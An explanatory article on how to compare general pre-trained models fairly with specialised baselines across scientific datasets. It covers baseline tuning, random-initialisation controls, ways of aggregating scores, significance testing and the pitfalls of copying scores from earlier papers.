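# Comparing a general pre-trained model fairly with task-specific models across scientific datasets

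## What does it mean to compare one general model with many specialised ones?

A general model, also called a foundation model, is a machine-learning model that developers train once on broad data and then apply to many tasks. *A Theoretical Framework for Understanding and Building "Any-task inference" Capable Foundation Models* (McDermott, Pollet and colleagues, 2026) quotes the standard definition from Bommasani and colleagues (2021), which says that such a model "can be adapted to a wide range of downstream tasks". A specialist is a model designed or trained for one task or one narrow family of tasks. Researchers have built general models for DNA sequences, satellite images, muscle signals, particle collisions and tables of data. The papers that introduce these models often compare them with competing models in a large results table, with a column for each model and a row for each dataset.

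### The vocabulary

A model is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights until the formula's outputs match the known answers, called labels, for a set of examples. For instance, a researcher might have a dataset of 2,500 molecules, each with a label that records whether the molecule passes from the blood into the brain. The researcher first splits the dataset into, say, 1,500 molecules for training, 500 for validation and 500 for testing. They use the training set to set the weights and the validation set to choose between versions of the model. They use the test set only at the end, and report the model's score on it in the paper.

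A hyperparameter is a setting that the researcher picks before training and that training does not change, such as how many questions deep a decision tree can be, or how far each correction moves the weights (the learning rate). In a default run the researcher uses the settings provided by the software or the original authors, while in a tuned run the researcher trains the model under several settings and keeps the one with the best validation score. The researcher must not use the test part to choose settings, because a setting picked for its score on the test molecules will look better on them than on new ones.

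The baseline is the rival method that a paper compares its new model with. It is often a specialist model, though it may be another general one. The baseline's score can be a copied score, taken from an earlier paper or a public leaderboard, or a re-run score, for which the researchers run the baseline themselves.

*DNABERT-2* (2023), which introduced a general DNA model of the same name, has examples of nearly all of this in its appendix. Its team re-ran a rival general model, the 2.5-billion-parameter multi-species Nucleotide Transformer, on ten yeast datasets and got an average score of 58.06, compared with 56.90 for the copied scores. These scores are Matthews correlation coefficients times 100, so guessing gets 0 and perfect prediction gets 100. The team ran two other rivals, HyenaDNA and a small convolutional network (which slides short pattern detectors along its input), at the default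 settings from their own papers. HyenaDNA fell short of its published results on one group of tasks, and one of the three possible reasons the team listed was that HyenaDNA needed a more careful hyperparameter search.

### Three ways to apply a general model

The easiest way to apply a general model to a new task is to leave its weights unchanged and give it labelled examples along with the case to predict. Tabular foundation models, which predict a column of a table, work like this. The model in Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) accepts up to a million labelled rows and predicts the missing column for new rows without any training on that table. McDermott and colleagues describe how this family of models works. The input is a sequence of labelled examples followed by an unlabelled one. During pre-training, the developers generate a large number of artificial sequences of this kind and train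 the network to predict the missing label. The drawback is that the whole sequence has to fit in the graphics processor's memory at once.

A researcher can also freeze the general model's weights and use the model to turn each molecule into a list of numbers (its features). A small classifier then learns to predict the label from those numbers. This is called linear probing when the classifier is a simple weighted sum.

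Or the researcher can continue training the whole model on the new task, so that every weight may move. This is full fine-tuning.

The choice of route can change how the models rank. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *EMG-FM-Bench*, applied nine pre-trained models to 19 classification datasets of electromyography, the electrical activity of muscles. Fine-tuning beat frozen features in 136 of the 171 pairings of model and dataset, and the average gain over all pairings was 13.3 percentage points of accuracy. MOMENT-Base had the best average accuracy with frozen weights, 52.2%, but fell to 46.8% with fine-tuning, while Chronos-2-Base rose from 29.4% to 56.5%. The same model came first both ways on only one of the 19 datasets. For language models, *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) found that fine-tuning often did better than the direct route of putting examples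 in the prompt, even with only 10 to 100 examples. A report that a general model lost to a specialist is therefore incomplete unless it states which route was used.

### Three claims and the baseline each one needs

If the general model outperforms the specialised ones, a reader may conclude that it is the most accurate method for the task, that it gives more accuracy for the same effort, or that pre-training helps. These are separate claims, and the same table of results can support one and refute another.

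The accuracy claim requires a comparison with the strongest available specialist. This can be a model tuned and run on the same data split, or the best published score (often labelled "state of the art") if it comes from that split. Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines*, describe the specialist's ordinary workflow as developing a model, tuning it and then training it, all with data from the target task alone. Since tuning is part of that workflow, a comparison with an untuned specialist does not settle the accuracy claim.

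Testing the effort claim requires a specialist given the same amount of time, computing or labour, so a fast, lightly tuned baseline may be the right choice. Prior Labs make a claim of this kind when they report that TabPFN-3.5 scores 130 Elo points above AutoGluon, a program that automatically trains and combines many models, in a fifth of the time. (Elo is the rating system used in chess. By the usual formula, a lead of 130 points means winning about two contests in three.) The reported time includes fitting and predicting on each dataset but not pre-training. Leaving out pre-training is sensible for a user who downloads the finished model, but not for a laboratory deciding whether to build one.

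Testing the claim about pre-training requires a baseline with the same architecture as the general model, meaning the same arrangement of layers and connections, but with random starting weights. Many results tables lack this baseline. A specialised model can't replace it, because a specialised model differs from the general one in design as well as in training history. If the comparison concerns fine-tuning, the researcher trains the randomly initialised model from scratch on the target task. If it concerns frozen features, the random weights stay fixed and only the small classifier is trained. The untrained network is still a meaningful baseline, because a large random network turns its input into many varied features, and some of these are often useful to the classifier.

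Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim (2026), in *Random Initialization as a Baseline for Time Series Foundation Models*, compared general models with both randomly initialised versions of themselves and specialised models on the same archive of time-series datasets. Over 183 pairings of seven general models with datasets, frozen pre-trained weights beat frozen random ones by 2.58 percentage points on average, although only one of the seven models had a statistically significant advantage of its own after correction for multiple tests. On the 24 datasets that every method could complete, three specialists at default settings had mean accuracies of 0.752 to 0.754, while the best general model, Mantis, had 0.731. The comparison was not closely matched, because each general model's score is an average over four small classifiers, whereas each specialist used its own, and the general models were not fine-tuned.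 Still, the results do not support a claim that these frozen models are more accurate than specialists, even untuned ones.

For DNA, Karpinsky, Mozziconacci and Delcey (2026), in *DNA Language Models*, trained DNABERT-2's architecture from scratch on 28 datasets and got an average score of 45.97, against 66.88 with pre-training. The pre-trained scores match those in the 2023 paper to the second decimal, so they appear to be copied, while the from-scratch scores are new. On the H3 dataset, the two teams' from-scratch scores differ by about three points (57.36 in 2023, 60.57 in 2026), which is small compared with the average gain of 21. Pre-training clearly helps this architecture. But ConvNova, a convolutional network, averaged 61.30 without pre-training, so most of the 21-point gain only brings DNABERT-2 up to the score another architecture reaches without it. DNABERT-2's remaining lead also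 varies by task. It scored 70.11 on human transcription-factor binding, against ConvNova's 47.22, but on promoter detection U-Net, an older convolutional design, beat it without pre-training, 81.20 to 77.37.

A high score is weak evidence that pre-training is responsible for it. In the muscle-signal experiments of Wu and colleagues, MOMENT-Small had the best average after fine-tuning, 60.1%, but the same model started from random weights reached 57.4%. The two Chronos-2 models scored lower, although pre-training raised each one's score by about 16 points. Across all 171 pairings of a pre-trained model with its randomly initialised version, the pre-trained version scored higher in 106, and the average gain was 3.3 points.

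A fair comparison may also need to train the random twin for longer, because it starts further from a solution. *Pretraining and Distillation Matter More Than Architecture Family for Label-Free Single-Cell Classification* (2026) gave the random-start models a longer schedule, and pre-training still did better, with 90.5% against 87.8% for one image model. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which used recordings of brain activity, found that frozen random twins matched or beat their pre-trained counterparts for three of six models on sleep data. But two random draws of the same twin differed by 0.030 on average, so a single draw is an unreliable baseline.

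The claim should also state how much labelled data was used. *A Lightweight Foundation Model for Collider Physics with Multi-Domain Adaptation* (2026) measures the benefit of pre-training with few training examples, where one would expect it to be largest. *Borrowed Models & Synthetic Pre-Training* (2026) points to recent work in the physical sciences suggesting that pre-training speeds up training and improves final scores even with millions of examples.

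### Why the best possible specialist cannot lose

On any one task, the best possible general model can only tie with the best possible specialist, which limits what a general model's win can mean. McDermott and colleagues give the argument, which they call obvious. For each input x (a molecule) and task t, there is a true probability distribution over the label y, which they write η(x, t). Under any scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities, the best possible general model outputs η(x, t), and so does the best possible specialist for a fixed task t.

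Real models work under limits, on memory for instance, and the argument survives that. Let S be the set of all predictors for task t that respect the limits. Take any general model that respects the same limits and fix its task to t. It is now a predictor for t, so it already belongs to S. The general models therefore form a subset G of S, and the lowest error in a set cannot be higher than the lowest error in one of its subsets:

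min { error(f) : f in S } ≤ min { error(f) : f in G }

The general model may even be strictly worse, because it has to infer which task it is being given. McDermott and colleagues give the example of predicting whether a patient will return to hospital within 7 days or within 30. A model that receives only the instruction "predict readmission" cannot give the right answer to both questions for a patient who is likely to return on day 20.

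The argument is about the best models that could exist, which nobody has. With 1,500 labelled molecules, a specialist's training may stop far from η, while a general model whose weights already reflect millions of other molecules may get closer. The limits are also rarely equal in practice, because the general model usually has more weights and has always had more data. So the inequality does not predict which model will do better on a given dataset. It does show that the comparison measures how close each method gets to η with limited data, computing and effort, and a specialist that loses today might win with more of any of them.

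### One dataset, four numbers

This example reuses the 500 test molecules, again with invented scores. The general model gets 400 molecules right, a score of 0.80. Its one rival is a specialist with three possible scores.

| Score for the specialist | Where it comes from | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | copied from an earlier paper | general model leads by 0.02 |
| 0.76 | re-run at default settings | general model leads by 0.04 |
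| 0.81 | re-run after tuning | specialist leads by 0.01 |

Three papers could each accurately report one of these rows, and together they would show a narrow win, a clear win and a defeat.

The accuracy claim should be judged against the tuned row. It fails there, but by five molecules out of 500, a gap that chance could easily produce. Whether the general model was also tuned matters too. The copied row is harder to use, because the earlier paper may have tested on different molecules. Still, the default run scored below the copied result, so the default settings probably understate the method's accuracy.

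The effort claim depends on how long each model takes. Suppose the general model takes one minute, a single training run of the specialist takes ten seconds, and the tuned score came from trying 200 settings, which took a little over half an hour. In one minute, the specialist could try only six settings. Testing the effort claim requires the specialist's score after those six, which is probably between 0.76 and 0.81 but does not appear in any of the three rows.

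The table doesn't show whether pre-training helped, whichever row the authors print. Testing that would require training the general model's architecture from random weights on the same 1,500 molecules. If that run also scored 0.80, pre-training would have added nothing on this dataset, even in the paper that reports the clear win.

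## How are results on many unlike datasets turned into one verdict?

Papers on general models usually cover dozens of datasets, scored with different metrics such as accuracy, correlation, or error in degrees. To rank the models overall, researchers have to reduce each model's results to one number. There are several common ways to do this, and the top-ranked model often depends on which one they use.

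In genomics, Xu and colleagues compared 13 models on the 18 tasks of the Nucleotide Transformer benchmark. Two of them are general models, NT-Multispecies 500M (NT from here on) with 500 million weights and HyenaDNA-1K with 1.6 million. Another, DASHA, uses no pre-training and instead automatically designs, tunes and trains a convolutional network for each task.

| Model | Average score | Average rank (1 is best) | Mean improvement over a simple baseline | Median improvement | Tasks won outright |
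|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASHA | 0.761 | 3.69 | 46.33% | 49.08% | 6 |
| HyenaDNA-1K | 0.708 | 6.92 | 41.20% | 43.36% | 0 |
| NT | 0.700 | 3.81 | 40.76% | 45.07% | 4 |

HyenaDNA-1K beats NT on average score, but its average rank is three places worse. DASHA's lead over NT looks decisive in average score (0.061) but looks like a tie in average rank (0.12). Xu and colleagues also report every model's score on every task, so readers can work out why the two measures disagree.

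### Average score

Write s(m, t) for the score of model m on task t, and T for the number of tasks. The average score is

average score of m = (1/T) × sum over t of s(m, t)

The 18 tasks fall into four families. Ten concern yeast histone marks, chemical tags on the proteins that DNA wraps around. The other eight concern promoters and enhancers, which control genes, and splice sites, where the cell cuts and rejoins RNA.

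| Family | Tasks | DASHA | HyenaDNA-1K | NT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancers | 2 | 0.480 | 0.462 | 0.499 |
| Promoters | 3 | 0.959 | 0.954 | 0.972 |
| Splice sites | 3 | 0.978 | 0.954 | 0.984 |
| Histone marks | 10 | 0.694 | 0.610 | 0.573 |

NT beats both HyenaDNA-1K and DASHA on all eight tasks outside the histone family. It also beats HyenaDNA-1K on four of the ten histone tasks, for 12 wins out of 18. But most of those wins are small, and NT loses by 0.135 on H3K4me2 and 0.144 on H3K4me3, which gives HyenaDNA-1K the higher average overall. Without those two tasks, NT averages 0.742 to HyenaDNA-1K's 0.734. Nearly four-fifths of DASHA's lead over NT comes from the same two tasks and H4ac, another histone mark.

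So the average depends mostly on the tasks where scores are widely spread. On the promoter tasks every model scores at least 0.93, which leaves little room for scores to differ. The choice of metric adds to the effect. The benchmark scores the histone tasks by Matthews correlation and the promoter tasks by F1, which combines the share of true cases that a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. Guessing scores 0 on Matthews correlation but about 0.5 on F1 when the two classes are equally common. DASHA's result on the main promoter task is 0.958 as F1 but 0.92 as a Matthews correlation, so averaging across both metrics mixes two different scales.

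### Average rank, win rate and Elo

Ranking avoids the problem of scales. On each task the researchers order the M models from best (1) to worst (M), give tied models the mean of their places, and average the places over tasks:

average rank of m = (1/T) × sum over t of rank(m, t)

Ranking the models discards the size of the gaps between their scores. On one promoter task, NT leads HyenaDNA-1K by only 0.017 but ranks six places higher, because five other models score between them. On H3K4me3, HyenaDNA-1K leads NT by 0.144, over eight times as much, but ranks only four places higher.

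A rank also depends on which other models are in the table. One of the 13 is a Wide ResNet, a standard convolutional network. It beats NT on nine histone tasks but DASHA on only three, so including it adds nine to the sum of NT's ranks and three to the sum of DASHA's. Without it, NT's average rank is 3.31 and DASHA's is 3.53, and the winner changes from DASHA to NT even though neither model's scores have changed. NT beats DASHA on 10 of the 18 tasks regardless of which other models are included.

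The average win rate is the chance that a model beats a randomly chosen rival on a randomly chosen task, with a tie counted as half a win. It is the average rank on another scale:

win rate of m = (M − average rank of m) / (M − 1)

For DASHA this gives 0.776, for NT 0.766 and for HyenaDNA-1K 0.507.

Elo ratings go one step further and fit a number R to each model so that differences between the numbers predict who wins:

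expected chance that i beats j = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_j − R_i)/400))

A gap of 400 Elo points means the higher-rated model has expected odds of ten to one, or a 91% chance of winning. Only differences between scores matter, so the scale needs a reference point. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a public leaderboard for models of tabular data, sets a random forest with default settings at 1,000. Any lower error counts as a win, however slight, so a model 400 points ahead might be better by only a thousandth on ten datasets out of eleven.

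Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) show in *fev-bench*, a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, that average rank, win rate and Elo put the models in the same order whenever every model has run on every task. In that case, a paper that reports all three has only one piece of evidence. The reversal caused by the Wide ResNet also occurs under Elo.

These summaries favour consistent models. Tschalzev, Lüdtke and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Aggregation*, added imaginary models to the TabArena leaderboard, which by then held 27 real ones on 51 datasets. An imaginary model that came sixth on every dataset could take first place by Elo and by average rank, because every real model does badly on some datasets. Another came first on more than half of the datasets and last on the rest, but missed the top ten on four of the five main summaries, all except the harmonic mean rank, which gives more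 weight to high places. The pattern also appears in real models such as RealMLP, a neural network that led the leaderboard when it opened, although Tschalzev and colleagues count only two datasets on which it reaches the best available performance.

Consistency is the right thing to measure for someone who wants one default method for unknown future data. It doesn't support a claim that a method is the most accurate on each task, because a general model can have the highest Elo rating even if, on each dataset, at least one specialist beats it.

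The mean win rate, a rank-type summary, is also harder to manipulate than other aggregation rules, according to *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026), which analyses leaderboards as elections. A developer has to improve across many comparisons and can't rely on one very large gain. The paper adds that a model already near the top may still need only a few well-chosen improvements.

### Counting wins, and near-wins

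The simplest summary is the number of tasks on which a model comes first. *Multi-layer Stack Ensembles for Time Series Forecasting* (2025) lists this count as "champion". By this count, DASHA wins the genomics table with six tasks, all of them histone marks. NT comes first on four tasks and ties for first on a fifth with its larger version, which has 2.5 billion weights.

Two similar models split the wins on tasks that suit them both. Without its larger version in the comparison, NT would have seven outright wins and would lead DASHA. A laboratory that enters five sizes of its own model may therefore reduce each one's number of outright wins and help a rival that enters only one model.

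A win count also doesn't measure how well a model does on the tasks it doesn't win. *RamanBench* (Koddenbrock, Lange and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on 77 datasets of Raman spectra, which record how a material scatters laser light. Partial least squares, the field's old standard method, ranked only 17th by Elo but came first on six prediction targets, as many as any non-general model.

Many differences are too small to mean anything, so some researchers set a tolerance and count smaller gaps as ties. A tolerance of 0.01 turns seven of the 18 results comparing DASHA and NT into ties. NT had won five of those and DASHA two, so NT's 10–8 lead becomes a 6–5 lead for DASHA.

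A wider band for near-wins can hide a consistent loss. If a near-win is any score within 10% of the rival's, HyenaDNA-1K wins or nearly wins against NT on all 18 tasks, although it loses 12 of them. By the same rule, NT wins or nearly wins on 15. Google introduced TxGemma, its general model for drug discovery, with counts that likewise combined "superior or comparable" results. Readers of such a count also need the number of outright wins and the width of the band.

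A fixed percentage also means different things at different score levels. NT scores 0.987 on the splice-donor task. A rival could score 0.889 and still be within 10%, though its distance from a perfect score would be more than eight times NT's. It makes more sense to base the band on the noise in each dataset. A gap of 0.01 is weak evidence on the enhancer tasks, which have only 400 test sequences each, but stronger evidence on the main promoter task, which has 5,920. Koddenbrock and colleagues apply a rule of this kind to the extreme case, scoring a target as a draw for every model if none learns anything useful about it.

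### Improvement over a reference

To make unlike scores comparable, researchers often divide by the score of a reference method r:

improvement of m on t = 100% × (s(m, t) − s(r, t)) / s(r, t)

Studies combine the results by taking the mean or the median over tasks. Xu and colleagues report both, relative to a simple baseline called Raw Probe. HyenaDNA-1K is ahead of NT on the mean but behind on the median, because a few large histone gains raise the mean and barely change the median.

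The relative difference between two models also depends on whether it is calculated from scores or errors. On the splice-donor task, NT scores 0.987 and DASHA scores 0.978, so NT's score is 0.9% higher. If error is one minus the score, NT's error is 41% lower. Both numbers are correct, so an author can report the more favorable one.

For errors, Shchur and colleagues use a skill score. For each task they divide the model's error by the reference's, take the geometric mean of the ratios, and subtract it from one:

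skill score of m = 1 − exp( (1/T) × sum over t of log( e(m, t) / e(r, t) ) )

In a geometric mean, halving the error on one task and doubling it on another cancel out, as they should, whereas the arithmetic mean of the ratios 0.5 and 2 is 1.25, which makes the model look worse than the reference. The choice of reference also doesn't change how the geometric mean ranks the models, provided that no ratio is extreme enough to be clipped.

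The same calculation on the genomics table, again with one minus the score as the error, gives a third result. DASHA's lead over NT shrinks to about a 4% lower error. HyenaDNA-1K, which was ahead of NT on average score, now has an error about 26% higher than NT's. It scores only slightly below NT on the splice and promoter tasks, but NT's errors there are so small that the gaps are large multiples of them. No formula can settle whether those small errors should count so much, because that depends on the biology and on how the model will be used.

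Skill score and win rate can also rank two models in opposite orders. In the probabilistic results of Shchur and colleagues, a combination of classical statistical forecasts has a higher win rate than the tree-based method CatBoost (45.5% to 34.4%) but a lower skill score (20.7% to 23.0%). The statistical combination failed to produce a forecast on four tasks, and the researchers gave it the score of a naive forecast on those tasks.

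### Normalised scores and small denominators

A normalised score puts each task on a scale that runs from a trivial method, such as always guessing the commonest label, to a reference such as the best specialist or a human expert:

normalised score of m = (s(m, t) − s(trivial, t)) / (s(reference, t) − s(trivial, t))

Normalised scores set the trivial method to 0 and the reference specialist to 1, because a raw score of 0.5 can be worthless on one task and excellent on another. They can mislead when the reference barely beats the trivial method, since each score is divided by the gap between the two. Suppose a trivial rule scores 0.50 on some dataset, the specialist has learnt almost nothing and scores 0.51, and the general model scores 0.56. The general model's normalised score is 0.06/0.01 = 6. If it then gets a normalised score of 0.9 on each of nine other datasets, its average is still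 1.41. A reader would take that for a 41% lead, although the model did worse than the specialist on nine of the ten datasets and beat it only where the specialist had learnt almost nothing.

*The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) describes how a few games dominate the mean score across Atari video games. Researchers normalise each score by human performance, and programs score orders of magnitude above humans on a few games, such as Atlantis. Many researchers now report the median instead, but the mean and the median do not rank the methods identically on the data that Dehghani and colleagues examined.

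TabArena and RamanBench use a variant in which the best model on a dataset gets 1, and the median model and anything below it get 0. Scores are therefore divided by the gap between the best and the median model. In the genomics table this gap is 0.308 for H3K4me3 but only 0.015 for one of the promoter tasks, so a gain of 0.003 adds 0.01 points on H3K4me3 and 0.2 on the promoter task. Setting negative scores to 0 keeps very poor results from dominating the average, but it also hides them. On that promoter task, HyenaDNA-1K would otherwise get −0.2 and the Wide ResNet −1.07, but both get 0.

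*TML-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on data-science competitions, normalises scores so that the worst entrant gets 0 and the best gets 1. With this method, one very weak entrant can raise the others' normalised scores. On the three-way splice task, for example, the Wide ResNet scores 0.457 and the best model scores 0.984, so HyenaDNA-1K's 0.956 is normalised to 0.95. Without the Wide ResNet, the worst score is 0.847 and HyenaDNA-1K's normalised score falls to 0.80.

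Tschalzev and colleagues describe another summary, improvability, which is the percentage by which the best model's error on a dataset is lower than the given model's. It preserves the size of the gaps between models and ranges from 0% to 100%. TabPFN v2.5, the leading general model on RamanBench, tops the table but has an average improvability of 19.0%, so another model is still noticeably better on a typical dataset.

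### The choice of datasets

The list of tasks is also a choice, though all of these formulas take it as given. If the Nucleotide Transformer benchmark had no histone tasks, NT would average 0.858, DASHA 0.846 and HyenaDNA-1K 0.831, and the general model would win. With only the histone tasks, NT would come last of the three. Nobody has a principled reason why ten of the 18 tasks should concern yeast histones.

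One remedy is to average within each family, then across families, so that each family has equal weight. DASHA's lead over NT then falls from 0.061 to 0.021, and HyenaDNA-1K goes from slightly ahead of NT to 0.012 behind. This is better than weighting each family by its number of available datasets, though someone still has to define the families.

Dehghani and colleagues named the general problem "the benchmark lottery". They ranked 55 language models on every possible selection of tasks from the eight in SuperGLUE, a test of language understanding. The 70 possible selections of four tasks produced six different winners and almost 60 different top threes. They also ranked 32 image models on a benchmark of 19 visual tasks in three categories (natural, specialised and structured images), and the best model depended on the category. They concluded that a method needs luck in the choice of tasks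 as well as merit.

More recent work only partly confirms this instability. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026) starts from it and looks for small sets of datasets that preserve the ranking of a larger collection. But several large benchmarks report checks on their own rankings, which proved fairly stable. When Shchur and colleagues gave every subject area equal weight, the order of their forecasting models hardly changed. In *OpenMHC* (2026), a benchmark of general models for data from wearable devices, leaving out tasks with few positive cases changed the average-rank order at two of the thresholds tried, but the same three models stayed on top.

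Whether a ranking survives reweighting seems to depend on how close the models' scores are and how unevenly the datasets are spread across kinds of task. A model that leads on most kinds of task will stay ahead under almost any reweighting. DASHA's lead comes from one family of tasks, so it disappears under some reweightings.

### What a significance test can show

Janez Demšar's *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (2006) shaped how the field tests results from many datasets. It recommended two rank-based tests: the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for comparing two methods, and the Friedman test, with follow-up tests, for comparing more than two.

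The Wilcoxon test compares DASHA and NT using the difference between their scores on each of the 18 tasks. It ranks the differences by size, ignoring the sign, from 1 (smallest) to 18 (largest), then adds up the ranks of each model's wins. DASHA's eight wins include the six largest differences and total 99.5, while NT's ten wins total 71.5. If there were no systematic difference between the models, a split at least this uneven would occur about 54% of the time (p ≈ 0.54), so the test gives no reason to prefer DASHA, despite its lead of 0.061.

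Ranks limit the influence of big gaps. DASHA's largest win, by 0.320, counts for 18, and NT's largest, by 0.032, counts for 12. This protects against one freak result, but it also discounts the large histone gains, which may be what a biologist cares about. The test also treats differences in F1 and differences in Matthews correlation as comparable.

A bootstrap interval estimates how much the summary would vary with another set of similar tasks. The researcher draws 18 tasks at random from the original 18, allowing repeats, and recomputes the summary. The researcher does this about a thousand times and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. For DASHA's lead in average score, the interval runs from roughly 0.01 to 0.12, which excludes zero. For the share of tasks on which DASHA beats NT, it runs from roughly 0.22 to 0.67, which includes one half. The data therefore support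 the claim that DASHA has the higher average score, but not the claim that it wins on most tasks.

Shchur and colleagues prefer such intervals to follow-up tests in Demšar's tradition, which return only a yes or no and which they describe as often too conservative. For each pair of models, they draw the same tasks for both, so a hard task counts against both. On their benchmark, the general model Chronos-2 clearly outperforms every other model, while the intervals for TiRex and TimesFM-2.5 overlap so heavily that either could be second.

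A non-significant result does not establish that two models are equal, since the test may have too few datasets to detect a difference. Tschalzev and colleagues, who run the Wilcoxon test on repeated splits of a single dataset, admit that they treat "not significantly worse" as "equally good" for convenience. Tests and intervals also cannot show whether a baseline had poor settings. If every specialist ran with a bad learning rate, the general model's lead would be highly significant but still an artefact of that setting.

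The most serious limit is that the usual calculations treat the datasets as independent, which they rarely are. Dehghani and colleagues point out that two tasks in their visual benchmark use the same images, one to count objects and the other to estimate their distance. In RamanBench, several datasets contain the same substances measured on eight instruments. A model that does well on one such dataset will probably do well on the others, so eight wins may be little more evidence than one. If every row of a results table appeared four times, the bootstrap interval would be about half as wide, even though the copies add no evidence.

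Koddenbrock and colleagues recomputed their ranking using larger units than individual datasets, first whole experimental collections and then whole fields of application. The same group of general models for tabular data led each time, which makes the result much more convincing than the number of datasets alone would.

The genomics table has too few task families for a check of that kind. Its 18 tasks fall into four families, and NT leads DASHA on three of them. With four pairs, the smallest p-value a two-sided Wilcoxon test can give is 0.125, even if one model wins every time.

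## Can scores copied from earlier papers stand beside newly measured ones?

A score copied from an earlier paper is comparable to a newly measured one only if the earlier team tested on the same examples, computed the score in the same way, and trained and selected its model under comparable rules. Readers of a results table assume that all the numbers in a row are comparable in this way.

Researchers who introduce a general model often run it themselves but copy the specialists' scores from earlier papers. Some copied scores are too low, which favors the general model, and others are too high, which favors the specialist. In the DNABERT-2 paper, for example, the copied scores for the Nucleotide Transformer were about a point lower on average than those from the team's own re-run.

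### Another split

A molecule's scaffold is its core, made up of its rings and the links between them. Molecules with the same scaffold often behave alike, and a random split puts some of them in the training set and others in the test set. A scaffold split avoids this by keeping all molecules with the same scaffold in the same set.

Researchers use scaffold splits because they are more realistic than random splits. A drug company trains its models on molecules it has already made and uses them on molecules it makes later. *Analyzing Learned Molecular Representations for Property Prediction* (2019) compared several kinds of split on data from Amgen and Novartis. On average, scaffold-split scores were closer to chronological-split scores than random-split scores were. On public datasets, the scaffold split was generally harder than the random one. A task-specific model's score copied from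 a paper that used a random split will therefore tend to be too high for a table of scaffold-split scores.

"Scaffold split" can mean either of two procedures, both of which begin by grouping the molecules by scaffold. In the deterministic version, the researcher puts the groups with the most common scaffolds into training and leaves the rarer ones for validation and testing. *Strategies for Pre-training Graph Neural Networks* (2019) describes this version. In the other version, sometimes called balanced, the researcher assigns the groups using a random seed. *Self-Supervised Graph Transformer on Large-Scale Molecular Data* (2020), which introduced a general model called GROVER, averages over three splits of this kind. Both papers put 80% of the molecules in training, 10% in validation and 10% in testing, so a short description of the method would be the same for both.

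*Instructor-inspired Machine Learning for Robust Molecular Property Prediction* (2023) calls the balanced version "much easier" than the standard one. This is probably because its test set also contains common scaffolds, whose chemistry is closer to that of the training molecules.

Adamczyk and Czech (2024), in *Molecular Topological Profile (MOLTOP)*, compared scores from two kinds of train-test split on MoleculeNet, a widely used collection of molecular datasets. Scores on the balanced split are often 5% higher, and up to 20% higher on BBBP, a dataset on whether molecules pass from the blood into the brain. Papers have nevertheless copied scores from one kind of split into tables based on the other.

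A gap of that size can change which model comes out ahead. Suppose a specialist scored 0.70 on the deterministic split of BBBP and would score 0.84, or 20% higher, on the balanced one. A new general model scores 0.80 on the balanced split. It leads the specialist's copied score by 0.10, but would trail by 0.04 if the specialist were re-run on the balanced split. The error would favour the specialist instead if the general model were tested on the deterministic split and the specialist's score were copied from a paper that used the balanced one.

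Copying scores can still work if the new experiments follow the earlier paper's settings. The 2023 paper reports its main results on the standard split, then repeats the classification experiments on balanced splits, following GROVER's settings. For that second table, it copies the rivals' scores from GROVER and another paper. The kind of split then matches, but the test molecules are identical only if the random seeds are too. Adamczyk and Czech avoid this problem by downloading fixed, deterministic splits from a public benchmark. They also note that R-MAT, despite its excellent published results, is difficult to compare with the other models because those results come from different datasets and splits.

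### Another version of the dataset

Two teams can use the same dataset name for different data. While collecting tables for TabArena, Erickson and colleagues found that earlier benchmarks had used one name for versions with different features, or even with a different column to predict. A score for predicting one column doesn't measure how well a model predicts another. Different features can also make scores incomparable, though less obviously, because a single informative column can make a hard task easy.

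This kind of mismatch can favour either model, but one common case probably favours the specialist. If a later team removes duplicate rows or a column that gives away the answer, the cleaned dataset is harder, and the older scores from the uncleaned version are too high.

The risk is greatest when researchers search the literature for scores by dataset name. The Therapeutics Data Commons, a public collection of drug-development datasets, has three datasets on whether a molecule blocks hERG, a channel that helps control the heartbeat. They contain 655, 13,445 and 306,893 molecules. A paper that reports "accuracy on hERG" could have used any of these three or a different dataset.

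*TxGemma* (Wang, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2025), which introduced Google DeepMind's general model for drug development, may compare a copied score with a new one measured on different molecules. The paper compares TxGemma with LlaSMol, a language model trained on chemistry, using scores copied from LlaSMol's own paper. For solubility, it matches LlaSMol's "ESOL" result with TxGemma's result on AqSolDB, a dataset of 9,982 molecules. ESOL is normally the name of a much smaller dataset, of about 1,100 molecules. LlaSMol has the lower error, at 1.150 to TxGemma's 1.250. If the two scores do come from different molecules, this difference doesn't show that LlaSMol is better, and the mismatch has put the paper's own model at a disadvantage.

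### Another way to compute the score

The best evidence on how much the scoring procedure matters comes from machine translation. Its standard metric, BLEU, scores a program's translation from 0 to 100 by counting the short word sequences it shares with a human translation. Before counting, the researcher has to decide how to split the text into words and how to treat capitals and punctuation.

Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021), in *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, took the finished output of one Chinese-to-English translation system and changed only how that output was processed.

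| Processing before scoring | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None | 36.6 |
| All text in lower case | 38.2 |
| Uniform punctuation and fine cutting into words | 39.5 |

The translations are the same in every row, yet the scores differ by up to 2.9 points. According to Marie and colleagues, a lead of 1.1 points would count in most papers as significant evidence that one system is better.

They also showed that a small difference in training data can be mistaken for a difference in method. Researchers often drop very long sentences before training and rarely report it because the step is so routine. In an English-to-German experiment, lowering the maximum sentence length from 120 to 60 word pieces reduced the score from 30.9 to 26.6.

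Marie and colleagues read 769 translation papers published between 2010 and 2020 to find out how often such mismatches occur. Copying was rare before 2015, but in 2019 and 2020 nearly 40% of papers compared their results with copied scores. In the same two years, 38.5% claimed a method was better even though the compared systems had used different data. The team looked for this mismatch only in papers that copied scores, so if both percentages are shares of all papers, as they seem to be, nearly every paper that copied scores had it.

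In those two years, 38 papers (17.4%) had five faults at once: they relied on BLEU alone, copied scores, did not use the standard scoring tool, ran no significance test, and compared systems that had used different data. Copying partly explains the missing tests. To test a difference between two systems, a researcher needs both systems' outputs on the same sentences, but an earlier paper usually provides only the final score.

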